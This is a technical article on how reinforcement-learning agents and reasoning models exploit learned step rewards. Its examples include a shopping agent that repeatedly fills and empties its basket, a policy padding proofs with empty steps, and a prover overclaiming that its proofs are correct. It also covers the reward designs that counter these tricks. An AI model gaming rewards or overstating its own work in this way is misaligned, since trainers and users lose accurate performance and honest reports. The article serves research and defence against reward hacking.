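# How to keep reinforcement-learning agents from exploiting learned process rewards

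## What is a learned process reward, and how can an agent exploit it?

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, something scores the result, and the training algorithm makes well-scored actions more likely. Developers now use it to train agents, which are language models that browse websites, run searches or call software tools over many turns to finish a task. The simplest way to score an agent is to check at the end whether it finished the task. Many developers also score each step. Nobody can write a rule for what makes every click or query a good one, so another model produces the step's score, which is called a learned process reward. An accurate process reward can give the agent much more information than a final pass or fail, but when the reward is wrong, the agent can collect it for steps that look like progress without finishing the task.

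### A shopping task and its two rewards

*WebShop* (2022) is a simulated store with over 1.1 million real products, in which an agent reads an instruction, then searches and clicks through results and product pages to make a purchase. *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) gives a typical instruction, which is to find double-sided, machine-washable decorative pillows, 28 by 28 inches, for under 30 dollars. Only a perfect match counts as a success. Suppose the store also has a basket. The agent then has four steps: search, open a suitable product page, put the pillows in the basket and place the order. A program compares the order record with the instruction and accepts or rejects the order.

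*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) treats a task like this as a chain of turns. The state at any turn is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A step is one turn, consisting of the agent's reasoning, its action, and the page that comes back. A rollout is a complete attempt at the task. The policy, π, is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each state.

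The agent receives an outcome reward once, at the end of the task, which is 1 if the order is right and 0 if it is not. The verifier is whatever checks the result. In this example it is the program that reads the order record, but in other tasks it may be a test suite or a language model. A process reward is a score for a single step, such as the click that opens a product page. It can come from a process reward model (PRM), which developers train specifically to score steps, or from a general language model with written grading instructions, usually called an LLM judge.

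### How a reward changes the policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils the family of methods called policy gradients down to one line. With the advantage A as the measure of how good an action was, it reads:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The factor on the right is the direction in which to change those weights to make action a more likely in state s. The advantage, A, is how much better the action turned out than some baseline. The update makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The formula has no term for whether the reward was deserved, so an inflated score for a useless click affects A in the same way as an accurate score.

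Older methods train a second large model to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that model. It samples several rollouts of the same task and compares each one's reward with the group's:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the shopping agent attempts the pillow order eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token the agent wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

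The same work also tested GRPO with step scores from a PRM. This version normalises all the step scores in the group in the same way, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. An extra step that scores above average therefore adds to the total. Both versions include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, normally an earlier copy of the same model.

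### Why trainers want step rewards

Suppose the agent takes fifty steps and the verifier rejects the order. The mistake may be a wrong size that the agent picked at step twelve, but the update penalizes all fifty steps equally, making even the correct ones less likely. Fifty steps is a realistic length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how to divide credit among an agent's actions, puts agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-repair setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

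*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that was rewarded only for correct final answers. The agent improved, levelled off after about 2,000 training updates, and never reached the score of Search-R1, a smaller published agent with 3 billion parameters. Part of the problem was that GRPO compares the rewards of several attempts at the same question, so questions that the agent always solved or always missed provided no training signal. A single run on a single task can't show that the missing step rewards were the whole cause, but this limitation of GRPO applies to any hard task with a pass-or-fail reward.

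*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) provides more direct evidence, comparing outcome rewards with and without step rewards on a data-analysis agent. With outcome rewards alone, the agent's entropy (the spread of its choices) fell to about 0.12 after 200 updates and the reward stopped rising. With step rewards added, entropy stayed near 0.18, the reward kept rising, and the agent scored higher than the outcome-only version on both test sets, reaching 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench.

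The gain is not dependable, though. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, finds that PRMs often beat outcome-level models at picking the best of several finished answers, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is much less clear and outcome rewards sometimes work better. A likely reason is that selection scores each answer once, after the policy has produced it, whereas training repeatedly changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are sparse but hard to cheat when the verifier is trustworthy, while a PRM gives finer guidance but can be biased, miscalibrated or open to exploitation.

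### Where the step scores come from

A PRM learns from labeled steps, and people provided the first labels. Annotators marked each line of a mathematical solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the PRM learned to predict the mark. The best-known dataset, PRM800K, required intensive human work on every step, an approach that *StepWiser* (2025) describes as generally infeasible for larger and harder datasets.

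Repeated rollouts are the cheaper route. To label a step, the trainer lets a policy continue from that point many times and records how often it succeeds. Choudhury's version for agents runs the policy repeatedly on the same tasks, finds every rollout that passed through the same state s and took the same action a, and averages what they went on to earn:

Q̂(s, a) = average later reward of all rollouts that took action a in state s

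If the agent puts the pillows in the basket in eight rollouts and six of them end in a correct order, that step gets a score of 0.75, the average reward. With a pass-or-fail reward and no discount for delay, this average equals the success rate. The PRM then learns to predict these averages for states it has not seen.

Liu and colleagues call the rollout estimate a label of value, meaning the chance of eventual success, and the human mark a label of correctness. The two can disagree: opening the page of the wrong pillow is an error, but it has a high value if the policy reliably notices and goes back, since it will still complete the order. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that correctness belongs to the step itself, while a success rate also depends on the policy that continues from it. The paper's two-stage correction of noisy rollout labels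 raised its PRM's average F1 score, a measure of how well the model tells right steps from wrong ones, by up to 27 percentage points. A gain that large suggests that the uncorrected labels were poor.

Continuing from an intermediate step is harder with agents than with mathematics. A trainer can resume a half-finished proof just by feeding the text back to the model, but resuming a shopping task requires restoring the state of the shop, including the basket, stock and login. Zhang warns that replaying the text of a rollout does not restore its environment, so two continuations that follow the same text may start from different states.

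This is one reason LLM judges are common in agent training. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) describes them as the flexible choice for tasks that have no PRM, especially open-ended ones where intermediate progress is hard to specify by hand. A judge scores the rollout so far without generating a continuation. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends this where rollouts are expensive, for example in conversations with real users, even though the labels are noisier. It is not settled which automatic source is better. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatically generated step labels can be worse than both LLM and human judgments, and keeping only the labels that several sources agree on makes them more reliable.

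Whatever its source, the score is a prediction or an opinion about the step. It is never a check that the order went through.

### What counts as exploitation

In the shop example, suppose the scorer rewards the agent whenever an item goes into the basket. The agent can repeatedly put the pillows in and take them out, and with enough repetitions it may receive more reward than an agent that simply buys them. The agent can learn this without malice or understanding, because if some rollouts happen to contain an extra basket click, those rollouts score higher and the update makes such clicks more likely.

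Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, give essentially the same formal test. Write Ĵ for the average reward that the training uses and J for average true performance. Going from an old policy to a new one, the sign of trouble is:

Ĵ(new) > Ĵ(old) while J(new) < J(old)

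Wahi adds that this misses some cases, because an exploit can also raise the score without changing quality. In one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but precision at the actual job, identifying defects, did not change. Exploitation therefore means that the learned reward rises while verified success either stalls or falls. Choudhury recorded a fall on household tasks in a text game, where success dropped from 82% to 70% while the process reward kept rising.

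*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines "reward hacking" differently, reserving the term for policies that do worse, by the true reward, than a base policy such as ordinary human driving. In its example, a traffic system is rewarded for average speed, and automated cars block the on-ramps so that the motorway runs freely. By this definition, an agent that starts from a base policy with 40% success, rises to 80% and then falls to 60% has not hacked its reward. The update-by-update test is more useful for deciding when to stop training or which safeguard to add, because the fall from 80% to 60% is what matters for those decisions.

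Even a careful designer cannot write a useful step reward that no policy can exploit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this is possible only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Training visits only a small part of that set, so the result doesn't rule out safe training, but safety has to come from limiting which policies training can reach as well as from the quality of the scorer.

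Two other faults produce similar symptoms but need different repairs. One is a flawed verifier. If the order-checking program ignores size, an agent's verified success will rise even when it buys small pillows that leave the customer unhappy, and changing the step rewards won't help. Wahi's J is therefore an idealisation, because in practice people measure it with tests or expert review, which also have errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had language models check answers to science questions against lists of criteria, then compared the verdicts with those of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of the criteria and wrongly withheld it on 4.4%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B did so on 5.5% and 2.4%. Wrongly giving credit is the more dangerous error because a policy can learn to seek it out. They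 also found that a strong verifier did not help where the list left out something important, such as conciseness.

The other fault is a scorer that is merely noisy. An agent can't exploit an error that has nothing to do with its behaviour. In Wahi's limiting case, the score is too high by the same amount for every complete output, so it ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does. (If every step gets the same bonus and the trainer simply adds the scores up, longer rollouts collect more.) Random errors do slow training and can badly destabilise it. In one of Choudhury's runs, with a PRM trained on only 10,000 rollouts, success fell from 64% to 32% before climbing back, which he attributes to noise in the PRM. The recovery distinguishes that run from exploitation, in which success declines steadily. Noise can still become exploitable, because once the scorer's weights are fixed, a mistake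 that arose by chance in a small sample repeats every time the agent triggers it, and a policy that trains for long enough may find it.

### Where a trainer can intervene

A trainer can try to stop the agent from repeatedly adding pillows to its basket and removing them in five ways. The first is to change the form of the reward, for instance by scoring each step on how it changes the state of the task, so that removing the pillows cancels the reward for adding them. The second is to count step scores only under certain conditions, such as in rollouts that end in a verified order or the first time an item reaches the basket. Third, the trainer can adjust the weight of the step scores relative to the outcome reward. Fourth, the trainer can change the scorer's data, either by adding examples of bad steps that look good before the agent's training begins or by adding the agent's latest attempts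 during training. Fifth, the trainer can use a KL penalty, a cap on the size of each update or early stopping to limit how far the policy moves from the behaviour on which the scorer was trained.

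## Why did some developers of reasoning models refuse neural process rewards?

These five interventions all keep the step reward and try to make it safer, but a trainer can also leave it out. The best-known example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to solve problems in mathematics, programming and science. On reasoning tasks, DeepSeek did not use a trained neural network (a neural reward model) to score either outcomes or single steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025, revised a year later) explains that a policy may exploit such a scorer during large-scale training, and that retraining the scorer takes extra computation and complicates the pipeline.

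### What DeepSeek used instead

DeepSeek used rules to set rewards. In mathematics, the policy had to put its final answer in a box, where a program could compare it with the known answer. In programming, the code had to pass a set of tests. Another rule rewarded the policy for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. Trained with only these rewards, R1-Zero, the project's first model, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest.

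DeepSeek could do without step scores largely because of its starting success rate of 15.6%. In a smaller version of the experiment, with a 32-billion-parameter model, it sampled 16 answers to each question. If every question had a 15.6% success rate, all 16 answers would fail only about 7% of the time, so GRPO would nearly always have a success to compare with the failures. Success rates vary more than that across real questions, but a shopping agent that fails all eight attempts has no success to compare. The method also depended on a capable starting model. DeepSeek's early runs with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and scores improved only when it moved to models of 32 billion parameters and more.

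DeepSeek did allow models to judge answers in some circumstances. The revised version names two kinds of check that resisted exploitation: rules, and a language model that compares a response with a known correct answer. The language model works well when the answer is a phrase or a sentence, but poorly for long or open-ended writing. R1-Zero tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so for R1 DeepSeek also rewarded the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced coding performance. DeepSeek therefore objected to learned scorers with no reference answer, but accepted a reward for a feature of the reasoning if a program could count it.

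### The abandoned process reward model

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* also lists a PRM among the project's unsuccessful attempts, with three reasons for dropping it:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- A model that judges steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it brings the costs already mentioned.

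The revised version keeps this list, in the same words, near the end of its supplement.

"Inevitably" is a much stronger claim than DeepSeek makes in its section on rewards, where it writes only that neural reward models "may suffer from reward hacking". DeepSeek cites earlier research for the stronger claim and reports no measurement of its own. In this passage, it doesn't identify the model it trained with the PRM, the PRM's training data or the length of the run. It concludes mainly that the PRM was good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but that its benefits in reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computation. DeepSeek adds that its failures do not show that the approach cannot work.

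The timing of the trial also matters. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps the course of research projects as graphs, could date DeepSeek's abandoned attempts no more precisely than to the early stages of the project. DeepSeek's unproductive runs with small models also came from the project's initial phase. If the PRM trial used one of those models, its disappointing result may reflect the model more than the PRM, but DeepSeek's account doesn't settle this.

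Monte Carlo tree search, another failure on DeepSeek's list, lends some support to the complaint about labels. The method explores many partial solutions and uses a value model to decide which to extend. Like a PRM that learns from rollout labels, the value model predicts eventual success. DeepSeek found a fine-grained value model inherently difficult to train, and could not get the policy to keep improving through its own searches.

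Later accounts add other reasons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists exploitation but also argues that checking whether answers were right gave enough training signal, and that the model would not have learned to correct itself if step rewards had tightly controlled its reasoning. The first of these added reasons is consistent with the AIME figures, but the second is conjecture. DeepSeek did avoid prescribing the content of the reasoning, because it wanted to observe what training produced unaided, but it published no comparison run in which step rewards suppressed self-correction.

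### What the published curve measures

The revised supplement's only direct evidence of exploitation is a graph from a training run with a reward model for helpfulness. As training proceeds, the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. DeepSeek describes this as reward hacking and limited its use of such rewards as a result. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used preference rewards, which come from models of what people like in a response, for only the final 400 of 1,700 updates. R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards alone for more than 8,000 updates.

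The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains the late start differently, saying that preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. On this view, the order of the stages protects the model, whereas DeepSeek's explanation depends on how long the learned reward is applied. A run that used preference rewards for the first 400 updates could help separate the two explanations, but neither work reports one.

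The curve is good evidence that a long run against a learned reward did damage in DeepSeek's own pipeline. It is much weaker evidence about process rewards, because the helpfulness model scored only the final summary of a response and ignored the reasoning before it. Codeforces is also a poor measure of helpfulness. Training a policy on one goal can make it worse at another even when the reward for the first goal is accurate, and we can't tell from the curve whether that happened or the policy exploited the reward. Human ratings from the same run would help. If people also found the later responses more helpful, the loss in coding would be a trade-off, and if they did not, the policy was exploiting the scorer. Choudhury's household-task run is more relevant evidence against PRMs, because the process reward rose while success on the same tasks fell.

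A PRM for mathematics might do better or worse than the helpfulness model. A line of algebra is usually right or wrong, which gives the PRM a clearer target than people's preferences among responses. But a PRM gives many rewards within one solution, so the policy can exploit the same scoring error repeatedly.

### Other developers had other reasons

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, also released a reasoning model in January 2025 that it had trained without PRMs. It presented the omission as a simplification, reporting that long contexts and a better optimisation method gave strong results without PRMs, value models or tree search. This is evidence that a developer can succeed without step rewards, but it doesn't show whether policies exploit them.

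The Qwen team at Alibaba built and released two PRMs rather than refusing them. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes what went wrong along the way. The team's first attempt used rollout labels, starting a new step at each blank line and generating eight continuations from every step. The team then compared PRMs trained on three kinds of label, testing how well they could pick the best of eight finished answers and, on ProcessBench, find the first wrong step in a solution.

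| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Accuracy when picking from 8 answers | F1 at finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders, though the differences in the first test are small. Taking the most common of the eight answers, with no PRM, scored 66.2% on that test. Zhang and colleagues trace the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A PRM that overlooks the fault does well at picking answers, because the answer is right, but badly at finding errors. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, a public model that learned from rollout labels, caught the error in 13.9% of these solutions, and every other public PRM in the comparison caught fewer than half. Four of the public models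 gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were largely grading outcomes.

A trainer who chooses a process reward model by how well it picks answers may choose one that is lenient towards bad steps, and a policy can exploit that leniency.

To address this, the Qwen team kept a solution in the training data only if the rollouts and an LLM judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. After further work on the data, the released models reached an F1 of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The larger model still missed about 42% of the errors in solutions that reached a correct answer. The smaller model beat choosing the most common answer when it selected among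 the answers of a 7-billion-parameter policy, but did slightly worse, at 69.9% against 70.2%, with a stronger 72-billion-parameter policy.

These results support DeepSeek's complaint about automatic labels and show that better filtering can fix part of the problem. The blank-line rule also shows how hard it is to define a step, since it makes the unit of reward depend on how the policy lays out its text. Zhang and colleagues only scored text that a policy had already written, so their results don't show whether a policy trained on these rewards would exploit them. They list the best use of PRMs in reinforcement learning among the questions they left unexplored.

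### DeepSeek's return to a learned reward

In November 2025 DeepSeek itself trained a mathematical model on a learned reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) explains that rewarding final answers was not enough, because a model can reach the right number through bad logic and many theorems have no final number to check. DeepSeek therefore trained a language model as a verifier, which reads a whole proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a first set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs.

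The verifier could exploit this reward too, by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing faults to justify it. Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults existed and supported the score. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

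The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work, because without specific training it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. If it keeps to the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the policy gives itself, and m is the rating of its self-assessment. Take a proof with a fatal flaw, so that s = 0. A policy that admits the flaw and describes it accurately earns 0.24, while one that claims a perfect proof earns nothing. With minor errors, where s = 0.5, an accurate admission brings 0.62 and a claim of perfection at most 0.50. Only a rigorous proof with an accurate self-assessment earns the full 1. The formula makes overclaiming unprofitable as long as the verifier is right about s. If a flawed proof deceives the verifier, the policy can still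 collect the full reward.

For that reason Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier as the policy improved, which DeepSeek had declined to do for R1 because of the resources required. They had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used further checks to confirm the faults it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed these checks, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1, the top score. They sent the remaining proofs to human experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The procedure fails when every analysis misses a flaw, because the flawed proof then enters the verifier's training data with a perfect score.

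The finished model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. They show that a policy can train against a learned judge of reasoning and become much stronger, which is evidence against any broad reading of "inevitably". Shao and colleagues report no run with a fixed verifier or without the meta-verifier, so the results don't show which safeguard was responsible.

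DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier checks every step but gives a single reward for the whole proof, so a policy can't increase its reward by adding steps that each look good. This is not a process reward in the strict sense. DeepSeek had changed its position on learned rewards where no rule could check the work, but it had not returned to rewarding individual steps. Others have gone further. MiniMax uses process rewards for agents, and a method called PRIME tries to reduce the resources needed to retrain the step scorer by updating it from outcomes alone.

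## How does the way step scores are added up decide what pays?

DeepSeek gives a single reward per proof, but a trainer who rewards every step has to combine the scores into a return, the total that training tries to raise. Depending on how the trainer combines them, the same scores can either reward the shopping agent for moving pillows in and out of its basket indefinitely or give it nothing for doing so.

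### One loop at three prices

Suppose the scorer estimates how close the agent is to a finished order. It gives the shop's home page 0, the search page 0.2, the product page 0.5 and the basket 0.8. These scores are sensible, and nothing below depends on a scoring error. The agent goes from the product page to the basket, then removes the pillows and returns to the product page.

If the trainer adds up the scores of the pages the agent reaches, this loop earns 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. If it rewards only increases in score, the loop earns 0.3 on the way in and nothing on the way back. If it also subtracts decreases, the agent gains 0.3 and then loses 0.3, so the loop earns 0.

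The next table adds an outcome reward of 1 for a correct order and gives the ordering step no score of its own. The last column shows how many loops an agent that never orders needs to get more total reward than an agent that buys without looping.

| What the trainer pays for | Direct purchase | Each loop | Loops needed to beat the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Increases only | 1.8 | 0.3 | 4 |
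| Signed changes | 1.8 | 0 | No number is enough |

An average of the step scores can't grow without limit, but it still rewards the loop. The direct route averages 0.5 over its three scored steps, and each loop raises the average towards 0.65. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) averages step rewards to protect against exploitation, but in the loss that trains the reward model rather than in the policy's return.

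Rewarding increases without penalizing decreases is an old mistake. Klassen's 2016 lecture on reward design, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm taught a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move gives a reward of -1, a move in the right direction adds 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. Moving forward and then back gives a total reward of 1, so a cyclist with unlimited time can collect more reward by repeating this than by reaching the goal.

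### Why signed changes cancel

The general form of the signed-change rule comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They call the score of a state its potential, Φ, and add to the task's own reward a shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor, γ, makes a reward count for less the later it comes, and a value of 1 means no discount. With γ = 1, the agent's route to the basket earns (0.2 − 0) + (0.5 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.8. Every score in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends are left. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, carries out the same sum for a rollout of N steps with any discount:

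total shaping reward = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The starting potential, Φ(s_0), does not depend on what the agent does. If the final term is zero, shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Klassen notes that the ranking of all other policies does not change either, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task.

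This holds for any potential, even a bad one. A scorer that rates the returns-policy page at 0.9 may send the agent there many times early in training and waste a lot of computation, but it can't make visiting that page the best policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. A trainer who prefers another formula therefore needs a task-specific reason to believe it is safe.

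The theorem has conditions that are easy to break in practice. One is that γ in the shaping formula must match the discount that the trainer applies to the return. Suppose a trainer uses 0.99 in the formula but adds up rewards without a discount. Each basket loop then lowers the agent's return by 0.013, which is harmless. If the trainer had written the same scores as distances from completion (−0.5 for the product page and −0.2 for the basket), each loop would raise the return by 0.007, a small gain that the agent can collect every two turns.

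The guarantee also depends on what counts as a state. The scorer normally reads the agent's whole history, which is longer when the agent returns to the product page, so it may score the second visit 0.55 instead of 0.5. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the history of states. Completing the loop does earn the agent 0.05, but that gain is part of the final potential and disappears if the trainer sets that potential to zero. Even without that correction, if scores stay between 0 and 1, the agent can't collect more than 1 in total undiscounted shaping rewards, however many times it repeats the loop.

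Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee is for a potential that doesn't change over time. Grześ adds that changing potentials can also work under fairly mild conditions. A trainer who updates the scorer between rollouts can keep the cancellation within each rollout by scoring all of that rollout's states with the same version.

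### The state where the rollout stops

Real rollouts end, and the final term, γ^N Φ(s_N), depends on the state they end in. Grześ gives an example with two end states. The first has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent receives 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second, so it prefers the second for any γ above about 0.1.

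Shopping agents usually have a limit on turns, which creates the same problem. Suppose the trainer gives a placed order a potential of 0 but forgets to do the same for rollouts that run out of turns. An agent that orders earns 1 if the order is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that stays in the basket until its turns run out earns 0.8 for certain. Any agent that gets fewer than 80% of its orders right is then better off not ordering.

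Grześ proves that setting the potential to zero at whatever state a rollout stops in, including when it times out, fixes the problem. The same page keeps its ordinary potential in rollouts that pass through it. In the example, the idle agent's last step then earns −0.8, which brings its total to 0. An earlier suggestion, to cancel the shaping reward for the last step, only moves the problem back one step, because the agent keeps the shaping reward from earlier steps. Long rollouts still need the fix. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that the leftover term makes the shaped objective different from the true one whenever the number of steps is finite. Discounting shrinks the term slowly. With γ = 0.99, 60% of the final potential remains after 50 steps.

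*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that, with this fix, every rollout that misses the goal has the same return. The paper deliberately keeps non-zero final potentials, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. Equal returns are a serious drawback for trainers who use GRPO, because when every rollout in a group fails, comparing whole rollouts teaches the agent nothing, just as with outcome rewards alone.

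Some information survives if the trainer credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. Without a discount, this return equals the outcome reward minus Φ(s), where s is the state before the step. In a failed rollout, the agent's choice on the search page gets −0.2 and its choice in the basket gets −0.8, so failing from a more promising position brings a larger penalty. But Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, which makes it a baseline. To reward the move into the basket as soon as it happens, the algorithm must evaluate a step by its immediate reward plus a prediction of what follows, as methods with a second model that predicts value can do.

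### How normalisation brings the loop back

Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the features of modern training systems that affect whether these guarantees hold. It matters a great deal for GRPO, which divides by a standard deviation. Some variants for agents normalise rewards separately at each turn. At turn 3, for example, they subtract the group's mean reward for that turn from each rollout's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation, then do the same at turn 4 with that turn's mean and standard deviation.

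Suppose four rollouts have all reached the product page after two turns. Rollout A spends the next two turns on a basket loop. B, C and D read the page, then B puts the pillows in the basket while C and D go back to the search page. The trainer sets each turn's reward to the signed change in score.

| Rollout | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Total | Total after turn-by-turn normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
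| A: into the basket and out again | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | +1.15 |
| B: reads, then fills the basket | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.15 |
| C and D: read, then go back | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.15 |

Agent A's pointless loop now receives as much reward as B's real progress. At turn 3, A is the only agent that gains, and the standard deviation is 0.13, so its +0.3 becomes +1.73. At turn 4, three of the four agents lose 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so A's −0.3 becomes only −0.58. The two changes no longer cancel because the trainer has measured them on different scales. In another group, the loop might reduce A's total. The guarantee no longer holds, and whether a loop increases an agent's total depends on what the other rollouts did at the same turns.

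Dividing by each turn's standard deviation is what changes the ranking here. Subtracting only each turn's mean would shift the totals of all rollouts that reached both turns by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged, though rollouts of different lengths would still shift by different amounts. *DeepSeekMath* used one mean and one standard deviation for all steps in the group. This puts the changes on a common scale but subtracts the mean once per step, so extra steps lower a rollout's total when the average change is positive and raise it when the average is negative. It is safer to add up each rollout's signed changes first and then normalise the totals.

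### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues (October 2024) showed in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that simply summing step scores can go badly wrong in mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an outcome reward plus the sum of a PRM's step scores. The PRM had learned from lenient labels, which marked a step as correct if any of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. A correct final answer earned 5, and each step could earn up to 1.

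The policy learned to write many short steps that did nothing. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and went on to steps consisting of an emoji or a single word. The return for this solution was 146.42. The PRM gave an empty step like "Step ready" only 0.12, but when step scores are summed, any score above zero raises the return, and 42 such steps add as much as a correct answer.

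Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold, η, from every score and pays nothing for what remains above zero:

reward for step k = min(score_k − η, 0)

No step can now earn anything, so needless steps at best cost nothing. Delta pays the difference between a step's score and the next one's:

reward for step k = score_k − score_(k+1)

The second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last step gets none. When the trainer adds up the rewards from step k onwards, the later scores cancel, leaving the outcome reward plus α · score_k, where α is the weight on step scores. Adding steps later in the solution therefore no longer raises the return of earlier steps.

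| Reward in training | Accuracy on the MATH test set |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 24.90% |
| Outcome only | 30.58% |
| Outcome + summed step scores | 11.16% after 1 epoch |
| Outcome + normalised step scores | 29.66% after 2 epochs, 12.36% after 5 |
| Outcome + Clip | 30.30% |
| Outcome + Delta | 30.68% |
| Outcome + Clip, then Delta | 31.44% |

The remedies prevented the collapse but added little benefit beyond the outcome reward. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combination changed accuracy on this test by −0.42 to +0.86 percentage points compared with outcome rewards alone. The normalised run shows that rescaling step scores doesn't fix the problem with adding them up. That run used ordinary scores instead of signed changes, so it doesn't test the broken cancellation described above.

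Delta looks like the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues but has the opposite sign. After the terms cancel, their rule leaves the score of the state before the step, which the step can't change, whereas Delta leaves the score of the step itself. If an agent has the right pillows in its basket, placing the order is the last step, so the return is the outcome reward alone. If the agent instead takes the pillows out and still orders later, the return is 0.5α plus the outcome reward. Delta stops the bonus from accumulating over repeated loops, but at each decision it still slightly favours delaying the end of the episode.

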